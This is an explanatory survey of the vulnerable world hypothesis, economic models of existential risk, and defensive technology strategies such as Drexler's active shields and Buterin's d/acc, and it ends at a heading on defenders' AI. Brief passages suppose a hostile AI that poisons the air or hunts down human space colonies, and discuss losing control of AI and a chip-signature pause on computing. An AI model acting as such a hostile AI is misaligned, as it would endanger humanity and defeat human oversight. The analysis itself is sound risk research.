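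Surveillance could also create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. In the formula, a system that let through a tenth as many attempts would bring no benefit if it also made people ten times as likely to attack. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, and Ćirković calls for more research.

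His other proposal is to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the black balls. But the map would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen suspects that some dangerous inventions become much easier once people know they are possible, and he points out that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several founders of leading AI companies.

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the hypothesis's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress need not continue. Even a few such people may be too many, however, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause a catastrophe and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody has measured this number, and most of these people might lack the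 patience or skill to use any but the easiest weapons.

### Has the balance ever changed much?

In 2023 Tabarrok argued from history that the offense-defense balance has rarely changed, even during technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and anyone with a phone now has more computing power than IBM had built by that decade. Yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. From 1980 to 2020, American military spending on computer security grew by about 4 percent a year, roughly in line with the growth of the online economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per person varied enormously from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

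Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and hackers need to secure their own computers, so a technology that favors attack may not change the balance of power much.

He later added that defenders adapt. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometer away, but the Secret Service responded with an armored car and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier. Predictions that assume no response therefore give only an upper limit on the damage.

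But adaptation can keep losses steady even when the balance has changed greatly. Suppose the countermeasure costs $9 billion. No carrier sinks, but the defender spends $900,000 for every dollar of drones, which is extreme offense dominance by the cost ratio. Adaptation also works only if a countermeasure exists, the defender can afford it, and it arrives in time.

In a 2024 reply, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested judging the balance between offense and defense by territory rather than deaths, because strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 percent. By that measure conquest has been very successful over the long run, although states have also grown by settlement,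 purchase and agreement.

Tabarrok's graph has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 1 to 10 deaths per 100,000 people takes up the same space as a rise from 10 to 100. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel objected that this makes very different death rates look similar. O'Keefe agreed, though he still found the lack of a trend interesting. He worried more about the worst conflicts, because none in the data killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several did in each later century. One reader offered the less alarming explanation that the peaks may be higher because countries now fight at the same time, not because each war is deadlier for those in it. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

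O'Keefe adds that a later return to balance did not help peoples who had already been conquered, and that an AI attacker might not need to defend against its own weapons. If an AI system made the air unbreathable, for example, humans would need sealed shelters, while machines that could maintain themselves would hardly be affected. This undermines Tabarrok's explanation in that case, though it doesn't show that any AI system could carry out such an attack.

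A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that there is no single offense-defense balance to track. In its example, one country must spend three times as much as its neighbor to seize half the neighbor's land, a ratio of 3. The neighbor could seize half the first country's land for a sixth of what defending it would cost, a ratio of 1/6. The product of the two ratios is 1/2, which is below 1, so the overall balance between the two countries favors attack. Border walls could raise the second ratio to 1 and the product to 3, which would favor defense.

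The walls may still be a mistake. A third country has a contagious pathogen but has never released it, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Once the walls keep travelers out, that country can attack more safely. If the ratio for that conflict is 1/50, the geometric mean of the two ratios, 3 and 1/50, is about 1/4. The essay leaves open whether conflicts should be averaged at all. For a country that one pathogen could destroy, the lowest ratio matters more than the average. A single graph of world deaths has the same weakness as an average, because it could stay level while one kind of attack became far easier.

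The figures for small groups are more relevant to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, and they give some support to Tabarrok. In 2018, Hanson had yet to see any data showing that individuals or small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, whose index of weapon lethality rose at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. These comments describe weapons that existed at the time, whereas the hypothesis is about one that might not exist yet.

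### What survivors can learn from history

People can study their civilization's history only if it has avoided extinction. If a thousand civilizations each faced a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, about 366 would last a century. Those survivors would look back on a century without extinction, just as they would if the risk had been zero. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

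Smaller disasters leave survivors, so their absence is better evidence about risk than the absence of disasters that would kill everyone. As with nuclear peace, though, the period since 1945 is too short to rule out a risk of 1 or 2 percent a year. Near misses help narrow the range, but experts can draw opposite conclusions from them. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on known near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low.

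The record also covers only the inventions people have already made. Tabarrok accepts that no statistical analysis can settle the hypothesis until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. His evidence is a reason to expect defenders to keep up with familiar threats, such as computer viruses, that do limited damage each time and give them a chance to respond. It is much weaker evidence that they could keep up with a new weapon whose first use could be decisive.

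Nielsen gives another reason not to take comfort from the past. An easy catastrophe may be possible even though none has happened by chance in the Earth's billions of years, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter. A scientist who understands the problem can search where the danger is likely to be. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

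Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts whose grains of magnesium each have a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen, so a strong spark and a little extra oxygen could start a fire that spread across the deserts. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and by then any of them could start the fire.

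## Growth and survival: economic models of existential risk since 2020

No civilization can survive indefinitely at a constant yearly risk, however small, so lasting survival depends on how fast the risk falls. Economists call the chance of catastrophe in a year, given survival so far, the hazard rate. The chance of surviving to a given year is

*e*<sup>−(sum of the hazard rates up to that year)</sup>

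so a civilization can hope to survive indefinitely only if its hazard rates add up to a finite total. The table compares three patterns that all start at 0.1 percent a year:

| Yearly risk | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Falls to a half in the second century, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 60% | 38% | 0 |
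| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the second row, the risk falls toward zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. In the third row, the first century adds 0.1 to the total, the second adds 0.05, and all the centuries together add only 0.2.

The arithmetic gives no reason to expect such a fall. Growth economists have proposed one, which is that richer societies buy more safety.

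### When protection cannot keep up

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft he revised in 2020, divides the economy into one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes safety. Safety includes anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe, from laboratory containment to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The hazard rate is

*d* × *C*<sup>*ε*</sup> / *H*<sup>*β*</sup>

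where *C* is total consumption, *H* is the total amount of safety, and *d* is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard rate by about *ε* percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety lowers it by about *β* percent.

Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 0.4 for *ε* and 0.3 for *β*. Doubling both consumption and safety then raises the hazard rate by about 7 percent. A society that always spends the same share of its income on safety would therefore become steadily less safe as it grew.

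Moving workers and scientists into safety can reverse this, but only within limits. In the model, a larger population has more researchers, who make everyone more productive. Let *R* be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the population grows by 1 percent. That growth also enlarges both sectors, which raises the hazard rate by *ε* − *β* percent. Even if nearly everyone worked on safety, better safety technology would lower it by only *β* × *R* percent. Protection therefore cannot keep up if

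*ε*/*β* > 1 + *R*

Estimates of *R* range from 0.5 to 2, so the limit for *ε*/*β* is between 1.5 and 3. Aschenbrenner's values give a ratio of 1.33, which is safe, but he finds it "surprisingly possible" that the true ratio is above the limit. He has no direct measurements of *ε* or *β*. His main evidence is that risk seems to have grown over the past century, even though people made almost no effort to prevent such catastrophes before then. This suggests that *ε* is larger than *β*.

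Above the limit, the world has something like permanent offense dominance, in which the means of destruction outgrow any protection people can afford. Halting growth would only delay catastrophe, because the hazard rate would stay at its current level.

### Why risk could rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a simpler hazard function:

*d* × *A*<sup>*a*</sup> × *x*<sup>*b*</sup>

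Here *A* is the level of technology, measured as the most that people could consume, and *x* is the fraction of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by doing without risky products. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly the hazard rate responds to technology and to the fraction consumed.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, as in their simulation. If technology doubles and people consume all the gains, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, *x* falls by half, which divides the doubled hazard rate by four and leaves it at half its original level. They could also hold the hazard rate steady and still consume 41 percent more. These choices exist because *b* is larger than *a*. Otherwise, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell toward zero.

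How much safety people want depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption makes another dollar worth only about 35 percent as much to them. Giving up 1 percent of consumption then takes twice as many dollars but costs about 29 percent less in well-being. Extra safety is worth buying when

*b* × hazard rate × *V* > *C*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>

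where *V* is the value people place on civilization's future and *C* is their consumption. The left side is the benefit of the extra safety and the right side is its cost in well-being.

In a poor society the cost is higher, so people adopt every new technology and the hazard rate climbs. Growth then raises the left side and lowers the right until the two meet. From then on, people choose just enough safety to keep the two sides equal, so the hazard rate is *C*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>/(*bV*). If *γ* is above 1, *V* approaches a ceiling while consumption keeps growing, so the hazard rate falls. When *γ* is 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

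Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the change in spending a "pivot to safety".

In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent, a figure that is commonly assumed rather than measured. The hazard rate peaks at about 0.18 percent in 25 years and eventually halves about every 170 years, which gives a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation started from the same hazard rate and gave a 19.3 percent chance.

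Safety spending can grow fast enough in these models even if people don't care much about the distant future. It does so in the simulation, which discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year. But *γ* has to be above 1. If it is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls about as slowly as in the second row of the opening table, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Most economists' estimates of *γ* are above 1, but they come from behavior such as investing and working, not from choices about the survival of civilization.

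### How faster growth can lower total risk

If danger comes from having a technology, total risk depends on how long a civilization spends at each dangerous level. Suppose a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year lasts 40 years, adding 0.08 to the total. At twice the pace, it lasts 20 years and adds 0.04. Moving faster brings forward both the dangerous stage and the safer period after it.

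Aschenbrenner simulated 30 years of population growth at 2 percent instead of 1 percent. The hazard rate rose faster at first, and even hundreds of years later, faster growth would still have looked like a mistake. But the chance of long-run survival rose from 19.3 to 20.8 percent, because richer people shifted to safety earlier. Faster growth helps in his model only if it leaves people permanently richer. When he simulated a boom followed by a slump that returned the population to its original path, the chance of survival fell by about 0.17 percentage points.

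Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, that if risk is low today and would rise to a high peak, stopping growth now might be better than going through that peak.

Whether stagnation is safer than growth depends on how low today's risk is and how far ahead one looks. In the 2024 simulation, the hazard rates from today onward add up to about 0.43 with continued growth. A world that stopped growing at today's annual risk of 0.1 percent would accumulate that much risk in about 430 years. If the annual risk were 0.001 percent, it would take 43,000 years. Stagnation would still carry more risk eventually, but someone who cared about the next ten thousand years could reasonably prefer it.

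The case for faster progress is weaker if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. If safety spending doesn't change and *ζ* is 1, speed has no effect on total risk, because doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, so total risk doubles. Stopping progress altogether would be the safest choice whenever *ζ* is above zero and inventing is the only danger.

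Existing technology and the invention of new technology probably both carry risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing technology poses a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that inventing at today's pace adds 0.025 percent a year, which quadruples whenever the pace doubles. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then carries a risk of 0.125 percent. At twice the pace, the same progress takes half a year at 0.2 percent a year, for a total of 0.1 percent. At four times the pace, the total is back to 0.125 percent. The safest pace in this example is twice today's, and slower progress would reduce both income and safety.

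Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say this rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises risk more than proportionally, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

### Jones on growth, life and AI

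The economist Charles Jones reached more cautious conclusions, largely because stopping technological development is safe in his models. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries a small chance of catastrophe. If *γ* is above 1, people eventually stop developing technology because more consumption is no longer worth the danger.

Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, he found that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. For example, suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption and *γ* is 2. Unlimited consumption would then raise a person's well-being by only a quarter, so even someone who ignored future generations should not accept a one-time risk of death above 20 percent to get it. If *γ* were 1, well-being would keep rising without limit as consumption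 grew, and enough consumption could justify almost any risk.

Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If every year counts equally, doubling a person's remaining life would be worth an existential risk of up to 50 percent. That calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the cases he considered, even without placing any value on future generations. If the danger falls within the next two decades, 5 percent could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

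Actual spending is far lower. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, when 1 percent of world output was roughly $850 billion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think his figure is probably much too low for their purposes, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that people take partly for other reasons. Even so, the gap suggests that governments don't buy safety the way these models assume.

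### The time of perils

In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a "time of perils", in which humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to prevent it. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the "hinge of history" and thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous. Ord also thinks the danger is temporary. In 2020 he put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six.

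People who hold this view have a strong reason to reduce risk now, because a civilization that gets through the dangerous period could last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the argument depends on risk falling enormously later. If the risk were one in six in every century, civilization would survive five more centuries on average. Removing all risk from the present century would raise the average to six, and the gain would be one century whether the constant risk was high or low.

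Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* states the same dependence explicitly, listing persistence as one of four factors that determine the value of trying to make a lasting difference. Persistence here means a low chance, per unit of time, of leaving the improved state.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, civilization would need an average risk of about one in 14,000 per century, which is about 2,400 times lower than Ord's figure. Tarsney notes that the Earth could support complex life for about 500 million years, and an even chance of lasting that long would require a risk of about one in 7 million per century. Natural disasters alone could exceed that, since the best available estimate only places natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century.

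Thorstad argues that supporters have mostly asserted this fall in risk without giving good reasons to expect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and offer the pivot to safety as one such reason. Their model produces a lasting but slow fall. At the pace in their simulation, the hazard rate would take about 1,700 years to reach a thousandth of its peak, much longer than the few centuries Parfit had in mind.

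According to one reply to Thorstad, space settlement could make existential risk fall faster. If ten planets each faced an independent one-in-six chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 60 million. But some dangers could reach every settlement. If just 1 percent of the risk came from such dangers, the chance of losing every planet would be about one in 600, however many people had settled.

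Ord expects the risks from war, disease, tyranny and bad values to be partly shared between planets, and the risk from AI that turned against humans to be almost completely shared. Supporters of settlement answer that some groups would move away to escape such dangers and would refuse all contact. A hostile AI could still send machines after them, and small colonies on barren planets would be easier to destroy than the Earth. Whether distance would protect them depends partly on the physics of attacking across space. Settlement beyond the solar system is probably far off, so civilization would have to survive much of the dangerous period before gaining this protection.

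### One planner and no enemies

These models assume a single planner who chooses the level of safety and counts the benefit to everyone. Real countries pay for their own safety measures, but the whole world benefits. If the 2024 simulation contained 25 equal countries that cared only about their own citizens, each would count one twenty-fifth of the benefit. They would begin spending on safety more than a century later than the single planner, when the hazard rate was close to 2 percent a year. The chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65 percent to under 3 percent. Treaties could recover some of the loss, but the optimistic result depends heavily on cooperation.

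Bad policy can also reverse the case for faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, dividing the risk from a given level of technology by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard rates add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance of survival. If it grows with time raised to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster growth is dangerous here because it brings risky technologies sooner but not protective ones. Some writers therefore want to steer the order in which technologies arrive.

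Another assumption is that spending on safety reliably reduces risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens when the productivity of safety research is unknown. In his scenario, a regulator caps the monthly risk of losing control of AI at close to 1 percent and gives a laboratory 30 months to develop its final model. Without protection, that model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 months with all the laboratory's computing power. If the research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, and the laboratory has to break either the cap or the deadline. Gan's figures come from forecasters' judgments, and he notes that nobody has measured how much risk such research removes.

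The models also leave out deliberate attackers. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive dangerous spending no matter how rich people are. A government that gives up consumption may spend the money on weapons instead of safety. Attackers also look for gaps in protection, so extra safety spending may achieve little until it closes nearly all of them. A hazard function with constant exponents cannot represent this pattern, because each 1 percent increase in safety then lowers risk by the same percentage.

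Finally, in the simulations, technology grows smoothly and people adjust their safety spending immediately. Suppose instead that one invention raised the hazard rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year and protection took ten years to build. The risk over that decade would rise from about 1 percent to about 5 percent, even if society was rich and willing to pay. AI could make the delay permanent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if the values of a transformative AI system are locked in before people recognize the danger, they may never take the measures that would have reduced the risk.

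## Speeding up protective technology, from 1986 to 2026

The engineer Eric Drexler wanted people to build protection against self-copying weapons before such weapons existed. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material first. Drexler feared that they could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could release them on purpose, and that they would consume living things as raw material.

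His answer was "active shields", which would act as an immune system for the whole environment. Microscopic defensive machines would already be everywhere, ready to destroy dangerous replicators while there were still few of them. Because the replicators would keep doubling, a shield that started after five hours would face about 260,000 replicators, and one that started after ten hours would face about 260,000 times as many.

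Drexler therefore wanted shields in place before assemblers left secure laboratories. He didn't expect local bans to work, because countries that obeyed them would leave the technology to those that didn't. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, likewise advises assuming that someone will eventually evade arms control and use the technology to make new weapons.

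Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the shields could be as dangerous as the replicators. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that nothing could prevent an artificial immune system from attacking the living world by mistake, as a human immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He preferred "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

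The mistake Joy feared is hard to avoid because a shield would have to detect replication at very low concentrations. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes replicators that spread thinly through plants and animals before they start to destroy them. If one microscopic object in a billion is hostile, and the shield wrongly attacks one harmless object in a million, it would destroy about a thousand harmless objects for every hostile one.

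Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could. Drexler later played down the danger of runaway machines. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper in which he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. According to *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil suspected that Drexler's change of position was largely political, and thought defenders would still need self-replicating machines to fight hostile ones. If Kurzweil was right, building the shield would require first developing the technology it was supposed to stop.

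### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom turned Drexler's demand into a general strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial value, at least while there are many independent states and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be fatal. People still have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and therefore over which comes first. Bostrom called using this influence differential technological development. In biology, for example, it means promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective equipment while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

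Faster progress in general, which Tabarrok favors, would shorten the dangerous gap between a weapon and protection against it, but speeding up only the protective research could close it. If a weapon will arrive in 20 years at today's pace and protection in 30, making only the protective research 50 percent faster would bring the protection in 20 years too.

Speeding up protective technology matters most if dangerous technologies will arrive whatever anyone does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, as long as research doesn't stop. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that discovery doesn't follow a fixed course, because the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent more than a tiny fraction of them. Institutions can therefore influence which dangers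 appear. But people can often reach the same capability in many ways. An attacker needs only one of the perhaps countless possible designs for a deadly virus, even if nobody ever finds most of them.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the strategy in *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, as a filter on a factory chimney does. Defensive technologies are separate from the risky technology and limit its harm, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as wind turbines do when they replace coal. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that changing the order in which technologies are developed can still help when a harmful one is already widespread.

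Solar power is good evidence that deliberate effort can change the course of technology. It became cheap after concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for decades of research. Fossil fuels had been in use for more than a century by then, though, and their harm built up slowly enough for people to notice and respond. With a weapon that could destroy a civilization on first use, people could not wait to see the harm before responding.

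### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the strategy a political aim in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding partly to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general. Buterin agreed that delaying useful technology does great harm, but he wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up. He favored those that make protection easier without giving more power to a central authority. He called his program d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

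Buterin divides protection into four domains:

| Domain | Threat | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weapons and broken supply chains | Missile defense, satellite internet, tools for local self-sufficiency |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, browsers that isolate programs, cryptography |
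| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who is at fault | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets, scam warnings |

In the physical domain, he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure more than any other protection. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains, not from blast and radiation. Local supplies of food and power would save lives without intercepting any missiles. They would also worsen the security dilemma less than a missile shield would, although a rival might still wonder why a country was preparing to survive a war.

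Buterin claims that free and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping a country of powerful local governments survive among stronger neighbors. Mountains also sheltered the people of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, who long lived beyond the reach of states. He finds the opposite of good government on the open steppes of Eurasia, where invasion was easier. Protection can also replace coercion, since faster vaccines leave less reason to restrict people's movements and secure computers leave less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

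A few favorable examples cannot show how often this happens. Castles also gave defenders an advantage, and lords used them to rule over peasants. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords. Much therefore depends on who controls the protection. Households can run their own air filters, but a missile shield adds to the power of the government that operates it.

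### Liability and a pause on computing

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that protective technology might take decades to build, while some researchers expected AI far more capable than humans within about six years. In response, he proposed two ways to slow dangerous AI in 2025.

Buterin would start with legal liability for harm. He thinks holding users liable gives the best incentives, because they decide what an AI system does. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that develop the systems or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding owners responsible for equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give a laboratory a financial reason to keep hackers away from its DNA-making machines. However, courts couldn't collect damages after a disaster that destroyed civilization, and Buterin admits that liability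 does little about armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would keep all of these chips running, so the bodies could not exempt a favored country or army. Home computers would not need the signatures.

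The scheme is hard to reconcile with decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. A pause would also slow any protective research that relies on AI. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

### What people have funded and built

Some of this work began before Buterin named the program. In 2021, a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu funded two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to Covid in India and later supported medical research there. Balvi has funded research on ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring, vaccines, cheap tests and software that searches public data for early signs of an epidemic. It requires the projects it funds to be open source.

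A community has since formed around the idea. Ethereum's developer conference held a one-day summit on it in November 2024, which Buterin (2024) introduced in *The d/acc Vision*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, advertised a defensive acceleration program at Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies. Much more money may come from the AI industry. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for protecting society from the risks of AI.

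Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and on tools that let people prove their identity without revealing private details. But he found that the leading vaccine and hardware projects were still proprietary, which he thinks makes it harder to win public trust. In early 2026 Nielsen wrote that people were working on many pieces of the problem but were nowhere near a convincing program for solving all of it.

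Fire safety gives an idea of what a mature program might cost. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it by 2014. Fire safety relies on safer building materials, enforced fire codes, and alarms and fire brigades for the fires that still start, rather than on matches that can't start a harmful fire.

### The asteroid-deflection dilemma

Protective technology can also be a means of attack. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. Asteroids a kilometer or more across hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. A perfect deflection system would remove that risk, but it would make the world less safe if it raised the chance of a deliberate impact by more than one in 500,000 a year. Sagan and Ostro warned against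 building such a system prematurely.

Defenders have the easier task, however. Almost any large enough push will make a threatening asteroid miss, whereas an attacker has to find one that already passes close and then steer it precisely. The attack could take years, and other countries could watch it happen. A state with that ability would probably have nuclear missiles, which are much faster. People can also build telescopes to find asteroids before they develop ways to deflect them. In September 2022, NASA took a step toward deflection when it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

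Nielsen thinks the problem is much more general, because any deep enough understanding of nature can serve both good and harmful ends. Researchers who learn how viruses evade the immune system can use this to improve gene therapies or to design more dangerous diseases. Safety features may not prevent harmful uses for long. The Arc Institute, a research organization, left viruses that infect humans out of the training data for Evo 2, an AI model of genomes. It then released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily add the missing data.

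Differential development can still work despite this objection if technologies differ in how much they help each side. Suppose an invention makes attacks 10 percent cheaper and protection 50 percent cheaper. The cost of attack relative to defense then rises by 80 percent, even though the invention has helped attackers. Some tools, such as building ventilation, have little offensive use. But nobody can confidently estimate how much many new technologies would help each side.

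### Who pays, who predicts and who decides

Markets supply too little protection when most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose an air filter costs $100, saves its owner $40 in illness and saves everyone else $200 by slowing the spread of disease. The owner has no financial reason to buy it, although society would gain a net $140. By contrast, airlines lose customers when planes crash, so they have strong reasons to prevent accidents. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

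Decentralization makes the funding problem worse, because open-source projects can't charge for exclusive access. Governments can pay through taxes, but Buterin worries about letting officials choose the projects. He has helped develop *quadratic funding*, which favors projects with broad support over those with one rich donor. A project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people each give $1, the project receives (100 × 1)<sup>2</sup> = $10,000, mostly from a matching fund, whereas if one person gives $100, it receives (√100)<sup>2</sup> = $100.

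The formula rewards popular projects, which aren't necessarily protective. Buterin concedes that a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. When one Ethereum program let people pay to reduce a project's funding, many users hated it. In his newer method, *deep funding*, jurors compare pairs of projects by how much each contributed to a particular result, and competing AI models extend their answers to thousands of other pairs. This may distribute money more accurately, but someone still has to provide the money and choose which results count.

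Even researchers who want to improve safety have difficulty predicting the effects of their work. Companies train AI systems on human ratings of their answers to make those answers more helpful and less offensive. Nielsen argues that this work mostly serves commercial goals and speeds up AI, including its discovery of dangerous technologies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method, has defended its overall effect. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe a world without the method. Funders can reduce uncertainty about effects by favoring protection, such as cleaner indoor air, that works against many threats and does little to advance new weapons.

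Some protection also seems to need a central authority. A town can filter its own air, but it can't make a distant company check orders for dangerous DNA. Nielsen notes that surveillance is important to biological, nuclear and aviation safety, and that it gives power to whoever does the watching. Cryptography might reduce this power, for example by letting a screening service check an encrypted DNA order without learning what it contains. Nielsen doubts that anyone yet knows how to design such systems to protect people without leading to authoritarian rule.

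Buterin replies that the center can also be a source of danger. He cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not accept that Covid spreads through the air. This is a good reason to avoid relying on one institution, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's point that a single uncooperative country could expose everyone else.

### Defenders' AI against attackers' AI

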